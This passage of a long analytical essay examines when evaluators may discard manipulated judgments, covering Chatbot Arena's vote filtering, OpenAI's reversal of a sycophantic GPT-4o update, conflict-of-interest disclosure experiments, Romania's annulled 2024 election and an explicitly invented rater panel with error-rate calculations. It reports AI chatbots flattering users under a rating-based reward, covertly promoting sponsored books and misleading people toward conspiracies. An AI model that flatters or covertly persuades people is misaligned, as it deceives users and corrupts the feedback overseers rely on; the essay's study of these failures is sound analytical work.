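Arena's current practice meets some of the criticism. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena lists retired models publicly and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. But developers may still test several versions, get the results privately, and withdraw the versions, whereas Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be public. Unless readers know at least how many versions were tested, they cannot tell how much luck contributed to a preliminary score.

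The ranking's finances have also changed. Arena's *FAQ* says that the company earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, AI laboratories and developers, so some of its customers may also appear in its rankings. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced that annualised revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of the service's launch. None of this shows that a customer has influenced a ranking. But the FAQ lists types of customers without naming them, so readers cannot use it to count how many method changes benefited each customer.

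Arena also removes votes outright, and its changelog discloses some removals in more detail than others. In July 2025, it reported that removing repetitive prompts cut about 10% of votes, and that fewer than 4% came from conversations in which users tried to find out a model's name. In September 2025, it began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" because it considers such votes arbitrary. In that entry, Arena didn't disclose how many votes it removed, what it counts as anomalous or which models gained. The filter may be sound, but it is the one that most resembles an accusation against particular voters, and Arena gives them the least information to check it.

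### OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained the decision in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

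In the second post, OpenAI admits that it was wrong to release the update after some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Its standard tests had looked good, and people who tried the new version in a limited trial seemed to like it, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

The posts contain much less evidence than explanation. They omit the trial's results and how often users approved of flattering and of candid replies. OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. The explanation is plausible, especially as the Anthropic study of Claude conversations also found high approval where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But outsiders could not separate the effects of the ratings and the other changes.

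OpenAI stood to both lose and gain from the verdict. It gave up an update that its own trial suggested people liked and publicly admitted a mistake, which makes the verdict more credible. But it also ended a run of bad publicity and reduced the risk that its model would encourage someone to act dangerously. A statement of who gains would have to list all of this, and readers could reasonably disagree about which interest was stronger. A running count would help more, because it would put the April reversal beside decisions where OpenAI's interests differed, such as the later withdrawal of GPT-4o.

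Some users value the behaviour that OpenAI tried to remove. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. The posts and comments date from July to December 2025, so they are not reactions to the April update. A commenter who claimed to work in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that it takes courage to seek help. Others said that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One cited Carl Rogers, the psychotherapist whose ideas Anthropic's researchers used to define distorted values.

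Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about such behaviour and 9.46% expressed serious concern. The near tie means little, because they counted words from fixed lists, a method that can easily misclassify sarcasm. The complaints are also specific. One user lost all motivation for a project after deciding that ChatGPT's praise had been empty. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), another user describes ChatGPT confirming their every suspicion about a colleague, most of which they later thought were mistaken.

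These accounts suggest that people may give a warm reply a thumbs-up because it comforted them as well as because it flattered them, and that the two reasons need different treatment. The accounts don't show that OpenAI was wrong to withdraw the update. But OpenAI could have published how people in its trial rated the two versions, separately for requests for facts and requests for support, so that readers could see whose approval it was setting aside.

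### Experiments on admitting a conflict

Disclosure can also make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another student who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In one group, the estimators knew about this conflict of interest.

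| Adviser's incentive | Average value suggested |
|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 |

Disclosure led advisers to add $4 to advice that was already too high. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but by less than an extra $3, so they made higher estimates and earned less than people who had not been told. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, or because they felt that a warning had freed them to pursue their own interests.

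The same three researchers found evidence for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They also found that people corrected better for biased advice when they saw it beside unbiased advice, which offers a partial remedy.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

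Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse it, and they gave better advice. Loewenstein worked on all four of these papers, so independent replications would be more useful than another study from the same group.

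Studies of professionals suggest that readers' reactions to a bare statement are hard to predict. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug if its trial was funded by a company rather than the US government, and they marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones. But when John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) gave some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements for 1,480 manuscripts submitted to a medical journal, the statements had no measurable effect on the reviewers' ratings.

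### Disclosures that give readers something to check

A laboratory that announces "we gain from this verdict" and publishes nothing else is in the same position as the coin-jar advisers. Its staff may press the charge harder because they have disclosed their interest, and readers may correct too little, too much or not at all. The statement is still worth publishing because critics can use it to decide which verdicts to examine, but it should not earn the laboratory extra trust.

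Reporting the result both with and without the disputed judgments is a much stronger safeguard. It resembles the side-by-side comparison that helped people correct for biased advice, and it lets readers reject the verdict without guessing the laboratory's motives. Readers also need the argument itself and the fact-checkers' reports, so that they have more to go on than the people in the coin-jar experiment, who had little besides the advice.

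A laboratory that must disclose its interests before the panel meets still has time to hand the decision to someone who has no stake in it, just as many of the advisers avoided a conflict by refusing the biasing incentive. The outside body that appoints the adjudicators should publish the disclosure, because raters who hear it from the laboratory's staff may feel that contesting the verdict means calling those staff dishonest.

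No experiment has tested the running count, and a laboratory with only two or three verdicts cannot produce a useful one. A laboratory could also manipulate the count by bringing a few trivial charges against results it likes, winning them and pointing to the balanced totals. Readers can catch this only if each entry links to the full decision and shows how much the result changed. Otherwise, a verdict that moved a figure by one point counts as much as one that moved it by 12.

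## A full test: the Romanian election annulled because voters were said to be manipulated

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in which more than nine million people had voted, partly because it found that an online campaign had manipulated the voters. The court could not check the voters' choice against a known correct answer. A laboratory has the same problem when it must decide whether a panel on the ethics of meat was manipulated.

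### From the first round to the rerun

The main source for the sequence of events is the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The Commission is a body of legal experts that advises the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that includes Romania.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2024 | Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, wins the first round with about 23% of the vote. He is to face Elena Lasconi in a runoff on 8 December. |
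| 27 November | Two candidates ask the court to annul the result, alleging illegal campaign funding and deception of voters. |
| 28 November | The court orders a recount of all ballots. |
| 2 December | The court confirms the result and lets the runoff go ahead. |
| 4 December | The authorities declassify and publish intelligence files on the campaign. |
| 6 December | The court annuls the election on its own initiative and orders the whole process to start again. |
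| March 2025 | The electoral authority excludes Georgescu from the new election, and the court confirms this. |
| May 2025 | Romania holds the new election, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, wins. |

Grabenwarter (2026), in *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control*, sums up the court's two main grounds. The first was voter manipulation, as the court found that the campaign had misinformed voters and that one candidate had gained from aggressive promotion that evaded electoral law and abused social media algorithms. The second was a breach of campaign-finance law, because undeclared sources had paid for part of the campaign. The court accepted that candidates may use AI and other digital technology if they do so openly. It relied on files from the foreign intelligence service and other sources, and referred to Romania's sovereignty, but did not explicitly mention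 foreign interference.

The Venice Commission did not rule on whether the court was right. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had asked it a general question about when a constitutional court may invalidate an election, and it declined to examine the Romanian decision, the facts behind it, or how the court came to reverse itself within four days. APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission*, a commentary by a Romanian human-rights group, states in its headline that the annulment "violated several democratic standards". The group drew that conclusion itself from the Commission's report, and some of it is persuasive.

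### The case for the decision

The court's defenders can argue that without the annulment, a manipulated vote would have decided who became president. The runoff was two days away, and removing a sitting president would have been much harder than stopping the election.

The Venice Commission supports several parts of this argument. It says that rules on campaign conduct and funding would mean little if judges had no effective remedy for violations, and that in extreme cases the remedy may have to be annulment. It finds no clear international standard on whether a court may reopen a confirmed result, and thinks new evidence of manipulation could be grounds for doing so. A judge may add up many small violations, and may treat interference from abroad as seriously as a violation by a candidate. A judge deciding how much of an election to annul may also need to consider the state's sovereignty,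 for example after a covert foreign attack whose effects are uncertain.

Lesser remedies would not have worked well. Courts should normally annul the vote only in the districts that an irregularity affected, but a TikTok campaign reaches the whole country. The court could also have let the runoff go ahead and left any illegal funding to prosecutors, but prosecutors did not send anyone to trial for bribing voters through TikTok until 22 months after the annulment. The winner would have been in office for most of that time.

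This is a good argument if the court had strong evidence of serious manipulation. The urgency is not evidence, because a false accusation two days before a runoff would be just as urgent.

### Messages and money

The Venice Commission treats what a campaign tells voters very differently from how it pays to reach them. Candidates' policy statements, which their opponents often call false, are usually value judgments. Freedom of expression protects them unless they amount to hate speech, for example. Given the European Court of Human Rights' past rulings, the Commission finds it "currently hard to see" how the form and content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment.

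Breaches of funding and transparency rules could justify annulling an election. A judge can ask whether a candidate's online campaign, including help from others, broke those rules, and whether the breach was serious enough that it may have influenced the result. Online popularity is not a violation. Attribution is difficult because anyone on social media can campaign for a candidate without the candidate's knowledge. The Venice Commission thinks outsiders should be free to do this, but under transparency rules comparable to those for parties. It also wants online political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor.

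This approach favours process criteria, since a judge can check who paid for a video without deciding whether voters should have believed it. The court's finding on undeclared funding meets that standard, but its finding on manipulation meets it only in part. A judge can identify a disguised advertisement, whereas a finding that voters were "misinformed" can easily become a judgment on the candidate's opinions.

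### Who paid for the promotion

Prosecutors have since accused a Romanian businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, of bribing voters to support Georgescu. The October 2026 indictment lists 874 payments worth $290,225 between 13 October and 27 November 2024 (Pușcaș, 2026, *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters*). Of these, 868 went to 105 TikTok users as "gifts", which viewers can send to people who stream live video. The other six were cryptocurrency transfers to two people.

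According to the prosecutors, Peșchir paid influencers to promote Georgescu and disguised the payments as rewards for creative work. He also gave gifts to voters who declared their support during live sessions, and users came to believe that voting for Georgescu would earn them gifts.

Buciu (2026) reports in *Stenograme* that, according to an arrest request in the case, millions of euros funded the promotion, while Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The sum in the indictment is much smaller. This may be partly because the investigators had separated the bribery allegations from the inquiry into campaign funding, or because they could document only some of the payments as bribes.

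Whether this was Georgescu's own campaign depends on what he knew. Pricop (2026), in *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*, reports that Peșchir initiated contact by approaching a volunteer who was collecting signatures for the candidate. Someone using Georgescu's account later told Peșchir that they were deleting their conversation and advised him to do the same. Transcripts described in Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026) show how word of Peșchir's involvement reached Georgescu and his campaign coordinator. This evidence makes it harder to see Peșchir as an admirer acting alone, but no court has yet tested it.

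BlackSeaNews' *В Румынии судят спонсора пророссийского кандидата Джорджеску за подкуп избирателей* reports that the intelligence files had already named Peșchir's TikTok account and that his case has gone to a court in Brașov. So the Constitutional Court had at least one specific lead that prosecutors later thought strong enough for a trial. But a charge against a Romanian businessman does not show that a foreign state paid for the promotion.

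Georgescu faces two other prosecutions, neither of which is about the promotion. *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the High Court allowed him to be tried with Horațiu Potra, a mercenary leader, and 20 other people for actions against the constitutional order. The trial opened on 9 September and concerns an alleged plan, made just after the annulment, to turn protests violent, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026). In November, prosecutors indicted him over an alleged €1.1 million fraud against a businessman who wanted credit, according to Reuters' *Romanian prosecutors indict former presidential frontrunner on fraud charges* (2026). A conviction in either case would not show that annulling the election was right.

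### Criteria fixed in advance

Romania did have some rules before the election. Candidates knew that they had to declare their funding, and the presidential election law had a detailed article on cancelling an election at a competitor's request. The court relied on a broad constitutional power to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure, and did not mention that article.

The Venice Commission calls a court's power to annul elections without a request "enormous" and wants the law to regulate it clearly and limit it to exceptional circumstances. Courts normally cannot choose their own cases. Deadlines for complaints would also lose much of their value if a court could act on its own initiative after they had passed. One could object that a court with a duty to supervise elections should not have to ignore fraud, but the Venice Commission replies that dissatisfied candidates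 and voters will usually complain if there is evidence. In Romania, two candidates complained within three days, but the intelligence files became public a week later. A rule that let candidates file late complaints based on new evidence would have covered this situation without giving the court power to start a case.

APADOR-CH goes further, claiming that Romanian law lets the court act on its own initiative only on proposals to amend the constitution. Whether or not that is right, the decision does not meet the first requirement. Candidates knew that hidden funding was illegal, but no rule specified how much hidden funding, or what evidence of it, would lead the court to annul an election without being asked.

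Most European election laws, like Romania's, give judges wide discretion over annulment. The Venice Commission warns that a closed list of grounds for annulment may not cover new forms of interference. It therefore asks for stronger procedural safeguards where judges have more discretion, so Romania's vague rules made a fair procedure more important.

### The same test for every candidate

The court found that hidden promotion had helped Georgescu. To apply the same test to everyone, it would have had to examine the other candidates' online support just as closely. Later reports suggest this could have been worthwhile. Buciu reports that someone diverted a campaign for a rival candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, and adapted it to support Georgescu. *Noi dezvăluiri incendiare din dosarul lui Bogdan Peșchir* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that Peșchir had at first helped another candidate, George Simion.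 Neither report shows that Ciucă or Simion broke the law. But if covert help for Georgescu was a reason to question his votes, investigators should also have asked who paid for any help to Simion.

The annulment treated the candidates alike, because they all lost their votes, but the later exclusion affected only Georgescu. In 2009, the Venice Commission found that most member states let candidates stand again even if their violations had caused the annulment, although a criminal conviction may change this. No court had convicted Georgescu over the election when the electoral authority excluded him.

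### The judges and their evidence

Parliament and the president appoint the court's nine judges for single nine-year terms. The judges therefore have no reappointment to seek, but they owe their posts to politicians, some of whose parties had candidates in the race.

The court's dependence on the intelligence agencies for evidence was probably a bigger problem. APADOR-CH complains that the court had no evidence apart from the agencies' information. The Venice Commission says that a decision to annul must identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and must not rely solely on classified intelligence, which may serve only as context.

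The Venice Commission's reason for the rule is that other people must be able to verify the decision. The court's defenders could answer that the files were no longer classified, but people who can read an agency's conclusions may still be unable to check them without the underlying data. A laboratory would have the same problem if it published a fact-checker's verdict without the sources.

Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, called the annulment a black stain on its history in an interview (Novacovici and Hera 2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*). He knows the institution well, but his opinion is not evidence that the judges were partial.

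### A chance to answer

The Venice Commission insists on some form of hearing or consultation even when a court acts on its own initiative. Candidates who stand to lose a mandate, and their parties, should be able to submit evidence and arguments, and the court should make sure they take part. The Commission accepts that hearings may have to be short, because election disputes must be resolved quickly.

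According to APADOR-CH, Romanian law does not guarantee such a hearing when the court annuls an election. This is a serious failure under the fourth requirement. With a hearing, Georgescu would have had to explain how he ran a national campaign without spending anything, and he could have challenged the agencies' claims about who was behind the promotion. Even two days would have been enough for written answers to a few specific questions.

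The group also objects that nobody could appeal the decision, and argues that the Venice Commission's standards require an appeal even from a constitutional court. But in its report, the Commission only prefers that a higher body review the first decision, and it accepts that in some countries the constitutional court is both the first and the last to hear such a case. The lack of a hearing is therefore the stronger objection.

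The voters had no chance to respond to the claim that someone had manipulated them. They did get to vote again, while most raters whose judgments are dismissed can't expect a second chance. But voters who still wanted Georgescu could not vote for him.

### Who gained

The Venice Commission wants advertisers to disclose their interests, but it does not ask a court to say who benefits from an annulment. In Romania, most of the beneficiaries were obvious. The candidates who had lost in the first round got another chance, and the sitting president, Klaus Iohannis, whose office had published the intelligence files, was to stay in office until a successor took over.

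Lasconi had opposed Georgescu, but the annulment also took away her own place in the runoff. *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor* (Dobran, 2026) reports that she still condemns it two years later. She had reasons both to welcome the decision and to resent it, which shows why it is hard to infer a motive from who gained and who lost. These interests are a reason to want evidence that the public can check, and the court provided too little of it. They don't show that the judges acted for anyone's benefit.

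### How much influence a court has to show

The Venice Commission sets a high threshold for annulling an election. Irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, though no one has to prove that they changed it. Romania appears to require that irregularities more likely than not affected the result, while Austria's Constitutional Court requires only that they could have. The Austrian court annulled a presidential runoff in 2016 without evidence that anyone had intended fraud.

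Requiring proof that manipulation changed the result would protect the methods whose effects are hardest to measure. If officials lose 5,000 ballots, a judge can compare that number with the winner's margin, but nobody can count the votes that a paid influencer changed. The Venice Commission therefore asks for transparent reasoning about such effects, and a court that acts on its own initiative must explain why it is convinced that they may have changed the result.

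Georgescu finished nearly four percentage points, or about 350,000 votes, ahead of the third-placed candidate. For the promotion to explain his place in the runoff, it must have won him about that many votes, or somewhat fewer if it took some of them from the two candidates just behind him. Lasconi, who came second, beat the third-placed candidate by fewer than 3,000 votes, so even a small effect on the other candidates' votes could have changed who faced Georgescu. The bribery indictment lists payments to about 107 recipients, too few for their own votes to have decided either place. To get Georgescu into the runoff, the influencers among them would have had to sway a very large number of viewers. Any payments after 24 November came too late to affect the first round.

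The promotion could still have decided the result. Opinion polls had put Georgescu far behind, and he rose quickly while the promotion was running. But a candidate with a popular message and a talent for short videos could rise just as quickly without it. The hidden funding is a reason to suspect that the promotion caused his rise, but it doesn't show how many votes the promotion won.

### Bradshaw v. United Kingdom

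The European Court of Human Rights used the Venice Commission's report in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about alleged Russian interference in British elections. The applicants argued that the UK had failed to investigate the allegations and had no effective legal framework to protect its elections. As Grabenwarter explains, the court accepted that there was credible evidence of interference serious enough to threaten the right to free elections. But it found no violation, because the UK had eventually responded with parliamentary inquiries, new laws and specialised government units.

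The court cited the report's warning about "a new era of information disorder" to support the view that states have a duty to protect elections from disinformation. It also cited the report on the difficulty of measuring how influence campaigns affect voters, one reason it gave for allowing the UK wide freedom to choose its response.

The judgment concerned whether a state had done too little, so it does not endorse the Romanian court's annulment, which critics say went too far. The European Court has also not applied the right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights to presidential elections.

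If nobody can measure an influence campaign's effect, a government can cite that uncertainty to excuse a modest response, and a court can cite it to excuse annulling an election without proof. A laboratory could likewise dismiss one panel because an argument may have swayed it and keep another because nobody can show that it was swayed. To prevent this, the laboratory has to decide beforehand what it will do when the effect is unknown.

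### How an election differs from a panel of raters

A laboratory can measure an argument's influence by comparing groups of raters. The Romanian court could not do this, because an election has no group of voters who missed the campaign but were otherwise the same. The Venice Commission points out that a country cannot really repeat an election either, because circumstances will have changed. When Romanians voted again in May 2025, they had heard months of argument about the annulment, and the leading candidate was no longer running. A laboratory can repeat its test with new raters who have never heard of the dispute, for a tiny fraction of what an election costs.

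Elections also have to end, because voters must be able to trust that their vote is final and the winner soon starts to use real power. The Romanian court had to either let the runoff go ahead or stop it. A laboratory can usually wait for better evidence, hold a hearing, or publish the panel's result with and without the disputed judgments, so it has less excuse than the court for skipping any of the five requirements.

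Because the ballot is secret, no one can identify which votes an influencer changed, and a voter who says she chose Georgescu before seeing any promotion cannot prove how she voted. A rater, by contrast, can point to a dated record of her answers. But secrecy also protects voters, because a court that wants to discard Georgescu's votes has to discard everyone else's too. A laboratory usually knows how each rater answered, so it can remove only those who gave the answer it dislikes.

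## A definition drafted and tested on a panel of raters

Suppose a laboratory recruits 1,000 raters to find out whether people think a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. Each rater discusses the question with an AI system, marks any point where their view shifts, and then chooses A (introduce the charge) or B (do not). Some of the systems argue for A and others for B. Before the panel meets, the laboratory records that it hopes B will win. The laboratory and all its figures are invented.

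### Choosing three criteria

The staff first propose three signs of exploitation: a false statement, a concealed sponsor, and "unfair doubt" about people or sources. They drop "unfair doubt" because readers seldom agree on when it is present. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), an automatic detector and human annotators agreed well about loaded language in articles (0.70 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about doubt (0.03 to 0.37). Judged by agreement alone, loaded language would be a better sign, but a sound argument can also use it, so the staff look for another sign that can be confirmed from a transcript.

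An overall score for manipulation would be no better. *CogManip* (2026) calls a correlation of 0.459 between an AI judge's scores and human scores strong evidence of consistency, but at that level one set of scores accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of annotators checked an AI scorer's labels for persuasion techniques. The annotators in each pair agreed with each other 75% of the time, but they would have agreed about 69% of the time by chance. The scorer also tended to follow the examples in its instructions, which were broader than the definitions the annotators followed. The staff therefore make sure no example in their guidance is broader than the rule it illustrates.

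They settle on this text:

> A rating is exploited if, before the rater answered, the AI system (1) made a false statement of fact about the charge or its effects, (2) concealed that someone had paid or instructed it to favour one answer, or (3) told a rater who asked for the opposing case that there was none. The rater must also have marked a shift of view at or after that point, or cited what the system said then as a reason for keeping their view. The answer chosen, the size of the shift and the rater's background are not evidence of exploitation. The definition applies equally to ratings for A, ratings for B and the accuser's opinions.

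The second paragraph ties the violation only loosely to the rating. If a rater hears a false statement about traffic but changes her mind because of a sound point about air quality, the adjudicators would wrongly flag her rating. They would also miss a rater who didn't notice that a false statement had influenced him.

### How many flags are wrong

The panel chooses A by 540 to 460. An outside body appoints adjudicators from both sides, who examine every transcript. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 ratings were exploited, and that the adjudicators flag 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. They flag 80 exploited ratings and 90 sound ones, so 90 of the 170 flags (53%) are false dismissals, even though the adjudicators are right about 89% of all ratings.

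The general formula is

share of flags that are false = (1 − π)f / [πs + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of ratings that were exploited, s is the share of exploited ratings that the adjudicators flag, and f is the share of sound ratings that they flag. The result depends heavily on π, as the table shows for the same adjudicators.

| Exploited ratings in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
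|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 93% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 11% |

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used this reasoning to warn US security agencies about screening their staff. If 20 of 10,000 employees were serious security violators, a test more accurate than any real polygraph could catch 16 of them, but it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

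A laboratory can raise π by examining only ratings it already has reason to suspect. But if it suspects them because they favour A, it has abandoned equal scrutiny. A safer reason would not depend on which answer the ratings favour, such as finding that one version of the system often invented statistics.

The laboratory can estimate its error rates by planting violations in trial conversations, but planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

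### When the flags change the winner

Of the 170 flags, 130 are on ratings for A and 40 are on ratings for B. If the laboratory discards all the flagged ratings, A goes from leading 540 to 460 to trailing 410 to 420.

This split looks suspicious, but it doesn't show that the adjudicators were biased. Two very different situations would produce it.

| | All exploited ratings chose A | Exploited ratings split evenly |
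|---|---|---|
| Correct flags on A and B | 80 and 0 | 40 and 40 |
| False flags on A and B | 50 and 40 | 90 and 0 |
| Sound ratings for A and B | 440 and 460 | 490 and 410 |
| Share of sound ratings flagged, A and B | 11% and 9% | 18% and 0% |

If every exploited rating chose A, the adjudicators treated the two sides almost alike, and most of the sound ratings favour B. If the exploited ratings were evenly split between A and B, every false dismissal removed a rating for A, and the laboratory would overturn a result that the sound ratings support.

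Discarding even a few ratings can change which model wins. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote in Chatbot Arena's data affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model. They deliberately looked for the worst case, so an ordinary filter would rarely do as much damage, but an accuser who can choose which votes to remove can do the same. The invented laboratory would need to remove 81 ratings for A to make B the winner, fewer than the 90 sound ratings its adjudicators flagged.

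A filter can also favour one side even if its criteria don't refer to any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people who had rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore made the panel stricter and reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better AI system.

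### The side-swap test

To find out whether the adjudicators favour B, the laboratory gives them 100 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair differ only in whether they support A or B, and the laboratory randomly assigns them to different adjudicators. The adjudicators give both conversations the same verdict in 70 pairs. They flag only the conversation that supports A in 24 pairs, and only the one that supports B in 6.

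The 70 matching pairs say nothing about which side the adjudicators favour. If they favour neither, each of the other 30 pairs is like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of six or fewer heads in 30 tosses is

[C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,6)] / 2³⁰ = 768,212 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0007

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads. A split this uneven in the other direction would have been just as striking, so the laboratory doubles the figure and gets a two-sided p of about 0.0014. Fair adjudicators would produce such a result about once in 700 tests.

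Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious and recommend a variant called mid-p, which gives a p-value of about 0.0009 here. Both tests lead to the same conclusion in this case, but they could disagree on a closer result, so the laboratory should choose between them beforehand. In their calculations, the mid-p test needed about 104 pairs on average for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 15 percentage points, and 43 pairs for a gap of 25. They warn against planning a study from these averages, but the figures suggest that a test with 20 pairs would detect only very large bias.

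The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If one adjudicator produced most of the 24 verdicts against A, the laboratory has learned about that person, not the whole group. The laboratory also should not count several judges' votes on the same pair as separate evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) analysed votes from ten AI judges and found that in up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant only if every vote counted as independent.

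The adjudicators flagged the A versions 18 percentage points more often than the B versions. False flags would produce a similar gap if the exploited ratings were evenly split (18% against 0%), but a much smaller one if they had all chosen A (11% against 9%). The match is rough because some of the test conversations contained real violations, but it makes the reversal from A to B hard to trust.

### Adding a second review

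The laboratory could have other adjudicators re-examine the 170 flagged ratings and keep only the flags they confirm. If they have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, they would confirm 64 of the 80 correct flags and nine of the 90 false ones. Of the 73 remaining flags, 12% would be false, but the two reviews together would miss 36 exploited ratings, compared with 20 for the first review alone.

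If both groups err on the same ratings, the second review confirms all 170 flags and achieves nothing. Real reviewers' errors will usually be partly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges from seven model families. With that correlation, nine judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones (9 / [1 + 8 × 0.39] ≈ 2.2). Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three higher-accuracy judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

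The table applies these correlations to the invented panel, assuming that they hold equally for exploited and sound ratings.

| Reviews | Flags that remain | False flags | Exploited ratings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 170 | 90 (53%) | 20 |
| Two, independent errors | 73 | 9 (12%) | 36 |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 111 | 41 (37%) | 30 |
| Two, correlation 0.56 | 127 | 54 (43%) | 27 |
| Two, identical errors | 170 | 90 (53%) | 20 |

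The AI judges worked on language and preference tasks with reference answers, so human adjudicators of a political argument may be more or less alike in their errors than the AI judges were. A laboratory can look for different kinds of reviewers. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models was only 0.07. But the majority vote of the three leading judges alone was more accurate than that of a mixed group of 11, so a laboratory should not add weak reviewers just for variety.

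The laboratory must also decide beforehand how to handle disagreements between reviews. If both groups examined all 1,000 ratings independently and the laboratory discarded any rating that either group flagged, it would discard 267 ratings, 171 of them sound.

### Four remedies, from mild to severe

**Publishing both results** is the mildest remedy because it takes nothing from any rater. The laboratory reports 540 to 460 with all ratings and 410 to 420 without the flagged ones. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) shows why readers need both. Removing suspicious answers cut one student survey from 133 people to 92. The share who knew about safe spaces fell from 67.7% to 62.0%, and Black students' share of the sample fell from 30.8% to 27.2%. A reader who saw only the cleaned figures would not know to ask whether the filter had removed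 real students.

The laboratory must keep the data that others need to repeat the calculation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports its results under several exclusion rules, but two of those results could not be updated for the strictest rule because the anonymised data lacked bot-check scores.

**Asking the raters again** after telling them about the influence is more intrusive but leaves the decision to them. A changed answer does not prove exploitation, though, because some raters will change their answer whatever the laboratory tells them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when people rated nearly identical exchanges in one dataset, their two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of cases. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

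The disclosure itself can also have an effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book, often with help from a chatbot that secretly promoted certain titles. They could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and they made that choice again after learning which titles were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout, even though they learned much less from the disclosure. Part of the fall may therefore have been a reaction to the debriefing itself. Most people who had kept their book still kept it, which could mean that they liked it or that the persuasion had lasted.

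A forceful correction may push raters past their original view. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot misled participants, and then another rebutted each of its false claims. Participants ended up believing the conspiracy less than they had at the start. That effect is welcome for a conspiracy theory, but in raters' views of a road charge it would replace one influence with another. The laboratory should correct the false statement in a sentence or two, without arguing for B.

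Disclosure before the conversation can prevent some of the trouble. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them cut the average shift in their attitudes from about 13 points to 6.3. Telling them only that it was an AI made no difference. The warning might also weaken sound arguments, so the laboratory should give it for systems on both sides.

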